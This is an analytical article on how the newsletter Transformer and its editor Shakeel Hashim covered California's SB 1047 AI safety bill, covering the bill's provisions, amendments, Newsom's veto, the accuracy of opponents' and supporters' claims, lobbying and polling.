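# Transformer's coverage of the SB 1047 veto and its aftermath

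## The newsletter, the bill and the veto

Transformer is a publication about the politics of artificial intelligence. The journalist Shakeel Hashim opened it to the public as a weekly newsletter in 2024. Its first months coincided with the fight over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety precautions from the developers of the costliest AI models. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Hashim reported on the campaign against the bill and condemned the veto in an editorial. In 2025 the publication covered Wiener's weaker follow-up bill, SB 53, until it became law.

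### Transformer and its declared interests

For a year before the launch, Hashim had sent a private weekly summary of AI news to several hundred people in government, academia and non-profits. Transformer's launch post describes the public version as a quick digest for policymakers with a focus on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Hashim said it would also include an occasional news article or opinion piece.

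Transformer's weekly edition of August 9, 2024 covers the growing opposition to SB 1047, a safety document for one of OpenAI's models and a departure from that company. Longer pieces were published separately, including one on July 10 about the investors and trade groups lobbying against the bill. The site's menu at the time had headings for the weekly briefing and for analysis but none for opinion, so the same writer's reporting and argument appeared together. In 2025, Transformer relaunched with a managing editor, a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area and a separate section for outside opinion. Its coverage of SB 1047 is therefore mostly the work of one person, while a small newsroom covered SB 53.

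In the launch post, Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated" and wrote that AI needs regulation. He also declared his conflicts of interest. He had worked as a journalist at *The Economist* and as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a hub of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. He had also advised many AI safety organisations on communications. The Tarbell Fellowship, a journalism programme, supported the newsletter and was itself partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research and advocacy. He wrote that neither had editorial control, but that "the potential for bias is there."

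The link to Tarbell has since become closer. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* now lists the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as publisher and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main funder. Funders have no part in choosing stories and do not review them. Transformer's staff page lists Hashim as a member of Tarbell's leadership team. When he covered SB 1047, Hashim already favoured regulation and had worked among the people calling for it, as he told readers. His handling of the opponents' case therefore deserves the closest scrutiny.

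### What SB 1047 required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated, capable of 10^20 operations a second, would need about twelve days at its theoretical maximum to perform that many operations. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning somebody else's covered model (training it further on additional data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

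The rest of the bill depended on its definition of a "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; and harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also covered other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had made no material contribution.

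Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the company would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and under what conditions it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The public would get a redacted copy, and the attorney general could demand the full one. The shutdown duty covered the developer's own training runs and the models and derivative models it controlled, but not copies in other people's hands. This limit matters for models that anyone can download.

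Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance each year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement for the attorney general. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves) or a model acting without a user's request.

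Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and the bill forbade developers to stop them or retaliate. This protection also applied to contractors and unpaid safety advisers. It covered warnings about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power had separate duties, chiefly to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

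Besides regulating developers, the bill provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to give researchers and start-ups access to hardware they could not afford. A consortium would have designed it by January 2026, but only if the state budgeted money for the work.

The attorney general would have been the bill's main enforcer. He could seek civil penalties for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the developer could face a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The developer could also owe damages. Courts would decide whether the developer had taken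 reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible developer would take. A judge could consider how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models.

### The August amendments

Several of these provisions were only weeks old when the legislature voted. Wiener had amended the bill on August 15 after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. The fullest list of the changes comes from an advocate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presents them as answers to the critics:

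- The Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, disappeared. Its main tasks went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine.
- The attorney general lost the power to seek civil penalties from a developer whose violation had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk of it.
- "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout. Care is the usual standard in American injury law, whereas opponents could read assurance as something closer to a guarantee.
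- Company officers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. An ordinary signed statement took the place of the certificate.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model had no obligations as a developer, and no agency could lower that figure.

The second change went furthest. Under the earlier text, a developer with a careless safety plan risked a penalty before anything had gone wrong. Calvin says that after the change, developers would face civil penalties "only" for violations that cause harm or imminent risk. That is right for the safety duties but slightly overstates the change to the bill as a whole. The final text kept penalties for retaliation against whistleblowers, and fines for auditors and computing providers, with no condition of harm. The attorney general could also still ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation, though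 Calvin points out that California courts grant such orders only against a threat of irreparable injury.

Some amendments made the bill more demanding. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them only to the new regulator. The rules for auditors also became binding.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had asked for much of this. In a letter that July, it offered to support the bill if it was amended. It mainly asked the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than penalise them in advance over the details of their safety plans. It also asked for the proposed new regulator to be dropped. Wiener granted much of what it wanted, but not all, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial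 California AI bill* (2024) describes this position as cautious support, which Elon Musk shared, and lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents.

### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from the legislature's history of the bill, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Vote |
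|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| May 21 | The Senate passes an early version | 32–1 |
| July 2 | The Assembly's judiciary committee approves it | 9–1 |
| August 15 | The Assembly's appropriations committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
| August 28 | The Assembly passes the bill | 48–16 |
| August 29 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| September 9 | The bill goes to the governor | |
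| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

Some sources give other figures for the last two votes. On the evening of August 28, Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that the Assembly vote was 41 to 9, and Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the members by name, with 48 in favour and 16 against. The early counts probably predate the final roll. The Assembly can let members change their votes afterwards, and the same day's journal shows one member doing so on an unrelated bill. For the final Senate vote, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives 29 to 9, one fewer in favour than the official history.

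Presenting the May vote as the Senate's verdict on the finished bill is a more misleading error. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 before the August amendments and most of the public campaign against it. By the end of August, nine senators opposed the bill, even though its text had become milder.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, or who thought that a state should not regulate possible threats to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

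Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. For him, the key question was whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, or on the system's actual risks regardless of both. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. A law aimed only at the largest models could then give the public "a false sense of security", possibly at the expense of useful innovation.

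Newsom also wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. On this view, the same model could warrant close supervision in one setting and very little in another.

He also asked for more evidence. He said regulation had to keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy", and he would not settle for a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He cited two examples of such work: the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was then preparing, and his own administration's studies of AI threats to California's infrastructure. He pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous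 thirty days, each directed at a specific and known risk. He promised to keep working with the legislature, and announced the same day that he was consulting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He said the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He was glad that Newsom accepted the risks as real, but wished the governor had raised his criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

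## Transformer's reporting on the campaign against SB 1047

On July 10, 2024, almost twelve weeks before the veto, Hashim published a report on the companies and trade groups trying to stop SB 1047. Two startup investors led the public campaign. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, had launched stopsb1047.com, a website that urged voters to lobby their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and advises new companies, had organised a letter from startups. Both firms said they were speaking for small companies. In its weekly edition two days later, Transformer replied that no Big Tech company publicly supported the bill, and that every major AI developer was either lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was.

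This was accurate. Meta and Google had both written to lawmakers against the bill, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports. But a company's membership of a trade group is weak evidence of its own position. A Microsoft lobbyist told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the company was officially neutral (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). Anthropic belonged to one of the groups but had offered to support an amended bill. Smaller firms could also have had their own reasons to worry, regardless of Google's views.

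The August 9 edition of Transformer shows that Hashim sympathized with the bill's supporters. He reported new opposition from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress. He included none of Li's arguments and half a sentence of Lofgren's, and his comments on both concerned their financial ties. He gave one sentence to a 14-page letter from a16z. But he quoted supporters, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, explaining their reasoning.

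On September 6, Transformer listed more endorsements, from a large group of academics, Elon Musk and the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. A week later, it reported that over 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies backed the bill. Hashim later cited such supporters to dispute a16z's complaint that the bill lacked serious input from AI developers and researchers. Their endorsements are weak evidence of input, since people can endorse a finished bill without having helped to write it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who had contributed to the drafting, was a better example.

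### Investors and donors

Li had attacked the bill in an op-ed for *Fortune*. Hashim pointed out that the op-ed did not disclose that her new company had raised $100 million from investors including a16z. He also wrote that Google was Lofgren's biggest donor. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, had made Lofgren's letter to Wiener public in a post, and Hashim thought this "perhaps" suggested that the firm had helped to write or distribute it. Lovely added that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from Big Tech and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

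Li's op-ed should have disclosed that a16z, the firm leading the campaign against the bill, had invested in her company. But the investment does not show that a16z asked for the op-ed or that Li would otherwise have supported the bill, and it has no bearing on whether she read the bill correctly.

The evidence about Lofgren is weaker. US law bars companies from donating directly to congressional candidates, so a total for "Google" normally combines donations from its employees and its political action committee. A member of Congress from Silicon Valley would probably receive a good deal of such money whatever she thought about AI.

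By September, Hashim and Lovely had a theory that a16z started misleading claims, which more reputable people then "laundered" until others cited them as fact. Part of this chain is documented. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi cited Li and a group of members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI's letter against it then cited Pelosi. Hashim and Lovely said the letter contained few actual arguments, although Fortune (2024) reported two: that regulation should be left to the federal government, and that companies would leave California.

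The link between a16z and Li's argument is a guess. Li could have heard the argument in many places. The California Chamber of Commerce had already complained about the shutdown rule by June, and legislative staff said open-source developers worried about it constantly.

### The bill at the time of the claims

In *Lies and deception*, which appeared in the week of September 20, Lovely and Hashim wrote that a16z had built its success on "misleading claims and outright lies". A month earlier, Lovely had written in *The Nation* that people connected with the firm had "brazenly lied".

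Legislators kept rewriting SB 1047, so whether a claim about the bill was false depends partly on when someone made it. One large revision followed a June 18 hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee staff's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prints the old and new wording together.

| Subject | Before the June amendments | After the June amendments |
|---|---|---|
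| Standard of safety | A developer could claim an exemption if it had "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities | No exemption; the safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk |
| Shutdown | Covered copies held by the developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under standard, non-negotiated licences | Covered "a covered model", and derivative models that the developer controlled |
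| Certificates of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury |
| Fine-tuned models | Stopped counting as derivative above 25 percent of the original model's computation | Counted as new covered models from 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost |
| Federal guidance | Developers had to "implement" it | Developers had to "consider" it |

### Proof that a model cannot be misused

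According to a16z, developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the dangerous purposes listed in the bill. Hashim and Lovely answered that the bill "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance, which its text said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and they were right about the June and July versions.

"Only ever" is wrong, however, because the bill originally used a different test, called a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. An April revision, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but kept the test. By early June,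 reasonable assurance had replaced it. The original test was closer to what a16z described, although it still didn't require proof, because developers only had to exclude the possibility "reasonably".

a16z's larger mistake was about the purpose of the test. Passing it exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties, but a developer that failed could still train its model if it took the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #69* that he seemed to be one of about five people who had understood this was an exemption, and that everyone else took it for a requirement. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* makes the same mistake, claiming that the exemption would force developers to guarantee their models against misuse.

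The exemption was also badly designed. The Chamber of Commerce complained of a catch-22, because developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it but could learn them only by training it. Committee staff agreed that this was confusing, and the June amendments removed the exemption. The claim about proof therefore exaggerated a real and confusing clause, and it was out of date by later in the summer.

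### The shutdown rule and open-source AI

Developers of open-source AI let anyone download and modify their models, and cannot switch off the copies afterwards. A law requiring them to switch off those copies would in effect ban open release. Li wrote that "this kill switch will devastate the open-source community", and a16z made the same claim central to its campaign.

Hashim and Lovely called the claim false, relying on Wiener's July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Wiener wrote that he believed the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivative models outside their control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

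The amendment did not make clear whether a developer had to be able to shut down copies outside its control. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of "a covered model", or the operation of all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out in its August 2 reply to Wiener that the words about control applied only to derivatives. On that reading, a developer had to be able to stop the model itself wherever it was running. Wiener could have answered that the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the rule did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer. But readers had to combine two definitions to see this.

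Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mostly sides with the bill's defenders, but calls this dispute "more ambiguous" than the others because of the bill's wording. The final amendments extended the condition of control to covered models. Li's claim was probably wrong about what the bill meant at the time, but the bill's text gave her some grounds for it.

Open-source developers had a better objection to a different part of the bill. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for other people's versions of its model until their fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to bring a model under the bill. Committee staff doubted that anyone could guarantee safety over that range, citing OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples begins to change a model's behaviour. Brookings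 adds that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was unreasonable in itself, though existing injury law might lead to the same result. *Lies and deception* does not discuss this objection.

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator made the most alarming claim, warning in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" because of the bill's penalty of perjury. About 140 startups signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

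The bill did include that penalty until August. It required a senior officer of each developer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. The officer had to describe the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The developer had to submit another sworn certificate within 30 days of releasing a model.

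But perjury in California requires a person to wilfully state as true something they know to be false. Suppose an officer certified that tests had found no sign that a model could help build a biological weapon, and a terrorist later used the model to build one. If the officer had reported the tests honestly, there would be no perjury. If the tests had found such an ability and the officer knowingly denied it, the false statement would be a crime even if nobody ever misused the model. In his July letter, Wiener wrote, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," and said that wrong predictions about a model's performance were not perjury either.

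Under the bill's text before June, a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But the firm argued that officers would have to swear to judgements about the size of possible catastrophes, and that an officer who left out some remote possibility might fear prosecution. It said lawyers would then advise companies to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which additional disclosure beyond a certain point was associated with worse decisions by analysts.

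The AI researcher Andrew Ng raised a related worry in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. Developers could not easily know whether they were complying, because experts disagreed about what counted as "appropriate" protection for a model. Ng suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they did not intend to lie, thereby conceding that the crime depends on intent.

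These are reasonable objections to sworn risk assessments, but they do not support Y Combinator's claim. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* cites an official estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on jailing people under the bill's expansion of perjury, but those people would still have to have lied. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. It also reports a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. Brookings thinks removing the penalty in August might make little difference.

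Hashim and Lovely were therefore right to call the jail claim untrue, but they explained it poorly. They wrote that the bill "would have no such implications" without telling readers that it had contained a perjury clause until the month before. They also criticised a16z for saying that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability", arguing that "this liability" applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. Wiener had said that only about criminal liability. Developers could face civil penalties without lying to anyone, so a16z's statement was accurate at the time.

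### The burden on startups

Hashim and Lovely dismissed the idea that SB 1047 would burden startups, because it was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener had said the same. In reply, Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the bill's fine-tuning rule, which had no minimum cost at the time. A company could therefore have come under the bill after spending much less than $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10^25 operations that triggered the rule would cost about $30 million, and less as computing became cheaper. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

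The rest of the firm's case on this point was weak. It said anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the June text applied a developer's duties only to those who used enough computation. It also said at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but their developers had trained them from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. No publicly released model had yet reached that threshold. To show that early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, the firm cited the sums they had raised from investors rather than the cost of training one model.

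Lovely asked why a startup that could afford to train one of the most expensive models ever built could not also afford basic safety practices. That is a good response about developers, but it doesn't address the far more numerous startups that build products on other companies' models. The firm warned that these startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the attorney general obtained an order to shut it down, an indirect risk that *Lies and deception* leaves out.

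### Federal guidance

Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and other members of Congress told Newsom that the bill required companies to follow voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Hashim and Lovely quoted Sunny Gandhi, a co-sponsor of the bill, who called the statement "incorrect on two counts", saying that the guidance existed and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

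Gandhi was right about the requirement, but only because the bill had changed in June. The earlier text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's. The members of Congress were describing that earlier version, which the legislature had abandoned about two months before.

Both sides were partly right about whether the guidance existed. NIST had published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), sent to Lofgren on August 11, acknowledges that the agency had issued only a detailed draft of its newer guidance on the misuse of the most powerful models. Gandhi was less careful than Wiener, stating flatly that the guidance existed.

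### Errors or lies

To show that somebody lied, a critic has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false, and Hashim and Lovely had some evidence of this. Wiener had told both firms on July 1 which of their claims he considered false, and why. By August 2, a16z's chief legal officer was quoting the line that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty", so the firm could not honestly go on saying that developers had to prove their models safe. But *Lies and deception* doesn't date the firm's claim about proof, so it doesn't show that the firm made the claim after learning it was false.

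The article cites an older case as proof of a habit. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden in a letter that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models reach their outputs, had been "resolved". Casado later retracted this but kept the claim pinned to his Twitter page. Hashim and Lovely called the retraction "confessing the lie". Leaving the claim pinned was misleading, but retracting a false statement is not the same as admitting to having known it was false at the time.

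The charge of lying about the shutdown rule is hard to sustain, because a16z had set out its reading of the rule clause by clause in a letter. In the same letter, the firm disputed Wiener's statement that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. It replied that the bill contained no such condition, and the June definition of a developer does not mention California. The firm also complained that the bill explained what did not count as reasonable assurance without defining the term.

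*Lies and deception* never mentions this letter, although Hashim had reported its existence six weeks earlier. He and Lovely asked a16z and Casado for comment and received no answer. They accepted that there was a reasonable case against the bill. They named the journalist Timothy Lee and the policy analyst Dean Ball as critics who had made it in good faith, but did not say what either had argued.

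## The editorial on the veto

Within days of the veto, Hashim drew on this reporting for an editorial, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. His argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would "simply" have made those promises binding.
2. The public wanted the bill, and so did many scientists, AI workers, actors and unions.
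3. The campaign against it relied on "outright lies".
4. Republicans would block any federal law, so the bill was the only realistic way to regulate AI in the near term.
5. Newsom vetoed it anyway because he did not want to alienate rich donors before a run for president.

The conclusion does not follow even if everything before it is true, because Newsom could have believed the false claims. Hashim and Lovely had called a16z's campaign "extraordinarily successful" that same month. If the campaign persuaded Newsom, he could have vetoed the bill without being afraid of his donors.

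The point about voluntary promises is mostly right. Kohler and Klaus (2024) report in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that supporters made the same argument, citing commitments to the White House in 2023 and a framework from a 2024 summit in Seoul. But the bill also required annual outside audits, protected whistleblowers and gave the attorney general new powers, so "simply" is too strong. Hashim also implied that careless developers would be liable for damage only under the bill, but Kohler and Klaus point out that American injury law already required them to take reasonable care. On their account, the bill would have given California a clearer statement of what such care involves and more power over a company that refused to test.

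Hashim wrote that SB 1047 might one day look like a missed opportunity "of historic proportions". He thought Newsom "may have made a grave miscalculation", because the bill was popular and voters had said they would hold him personally responsible for a future AI catastrophe. He was much surer that a more expansive bill had "even less chance of passing". He did not consider a narrower bill, but Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to SB 1047, quotes the critic Dean Ball, who responded to the veto by proposing to break the bill into smaller pieces on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

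### Donors, lobbyists and ambition

Hashim's main example of a donor is Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Politico's *Scott Wiener made Big Tech big mad* (2024) confirms that Conway lobbied hard against the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote. Capitol Weekly, which covers California politics, describes Conway as someone Newsom listens to on technology, but says it does not know what effect he has on bills.

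Hashim went further and wrote that Conway was "seemingly threatening to ruin Wiener's career". He appears to have based this on a remark that an unnamed confidant of Conway made to The Information, a technology news site. Politico quotes the confidant as saying that the fight would "definitely have implications on anything he does for the future". This could be a threat that Conway sent through the confidant, or the confidant's own guess about Wiener's prospects. Conway's motive is also unclear. The anonymous campaigners behind the account on Astral Codex Ten thought he was probably first among the people to whom Newsom owed favours, but the blog's author could not fully explain why Conway, who had no more invested in AI than many other people, cared so much about this bill.

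The editorial also points to Jason Kinney, whom a16z hired as a lobbyist. Capitol Weekly says that Kinney and Newsom have been friends for decades and that Kinney's firm, Axiom Advisors, is among the state's highest-earning lobbying firms. Kinney had advised Newsom while companies paid Kinney to influence the governor and his staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) examined this double role after Newsom attended Kinney's birthday dinner during the pandemic.

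So a16z paid for access to the governor, presumably because it expected access to help. Hashim does not say what Kinney told Newsom about SB 1047, or whether they discussed it. The bill's supporters had access as well. The public broadcaster KQED reports that industry insiders on both sides lobbied heavily, as did Hollywood celebrities. Elon Musk, a billionaire, was one of the bill's best-known supporters.

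The opponents had much more money, though nobody can say exactly how much they spent on this bill. The Hill's *AI bills stacking up in California* reports that large technology companies spent more than $5 million lobbying against it. The Los Angeles Times puts spending by Facebook and Google in the first half of 2024 at nearly $800,000, but that sum covered dozens of other policies too. The Hill's total may also include spending on other bills, because California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on without dividing the money among them.

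The best evidence that lobbying mattered is a remark Newsom made to an interviewer days before the veto. He said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been joking, but it would be an odd remark from a governor who had already decided the question on principle.

Hashim offers no direct evidence for the claim about presidential ambition. Others in California politics made the same guess. In *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), the consultant Catie Stewart, who used to work for Wiener, said that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a presidential run. But the same article also gives an explanation that doesn't depend on ambition or donors. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill against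 so much organised local opposition, particularly from the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue.

Newsom may also have vetoed the bill to please Nancy Pelosi, who opposed it. Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress, and Politico reports that some of his backers saw her opposition as a way to help her daughter Christine, a likely rival for the seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". If Newsom did want to please her, the veto was a favour to a political ally rather than a surrender to billionaires.

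His record is inconclusive, though donations and friendships clearly did not give the industry everything it wanted. He had twice vetoed bills requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, despite strong support from the Teamsters union. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, notes that he also vetoed a privacy bill that the state's own privacy agency had co-sponsored. But in the same year he signed limits on "addictive" social media feeds for children over the objections of a trade group that represented Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. In 2022 he signed a children's privacy law and was angry when another trade group sued to block it.

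### What the polls asked

Hashim wrote that Newsom had ignored his constituents and that polling showed "overwhelming public support" for AI regulation, but he gave no figures. Most of the polling figures in circulation came from the bill's sponsors and their allies. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose action fund co-sponsored SB 1047, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Another co-sponsor paid for the national survey described in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

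The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates regulation, ran its own polls, including one published as *Poll*. Opponents released *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a survey by the firm Bold Decision that Rosenblatt (2024) describes. After complaints about its wording, AIPI wrote another set of questions with Ball and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

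| Pollster and dates in 2024 | Paid for or worded by | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 18–22 | Center for AI Safety | 800 likely California voters | 77% support, rising to 82% after more information |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| Bold Decision, August 9–12 | Released by opponents | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
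| YouGov, September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 voters nationwide | 80% want Newsom to sign |
| AIPI, September 13–14 | AIPI and Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The Binder question described a proposal to make companies test powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could cause a catastrophe, such as an attack on the power grid. It included no argument against the proposal. Support reached 82 percent only after voters received information about the main provisions. In the same survey, 66 percent did not trust technology companies to focus enough on safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cited both numbers as "recent polling" without mentioning that the center had commissioned the survey.

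AIPI's August poll tested arguments from both sides, but its version of the opponents' case included the accusation that supporters were fear-mongering, which might put off a voter who was only worried about innovation. The larger problem is that AIPI asked about the bill before the amendments of August 15, and its respondents disliked several of the changes Wiener was about to make. 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 56 percent wanted to keep the proposed new regulator. The 65 percent who supported the bill were therefore supporting a stricter version than the one Newsom vetoed.

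The opponents' poll was much worse, and is close to worthless as a measure of what Californians thought about SB 1047. The voters polled heard that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California, but they heard no argument in favour of the bill.

The main question in the poll Ball helped write mentioned the safety protocols, audits, new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' worry about open-source AI and concentrated power, and the supporters' worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill. Support was weaker when the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, with 48 percent agreeing with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics.

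Sponsorship doesn't account for the public support, since a critic's wording produced nearly the same result as AIPI's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later surveyed 1,601 Californian adults without the campaign's sponsorship and found that majorities favored putting safety before innovation and requiring companies to test their most advanced systems.

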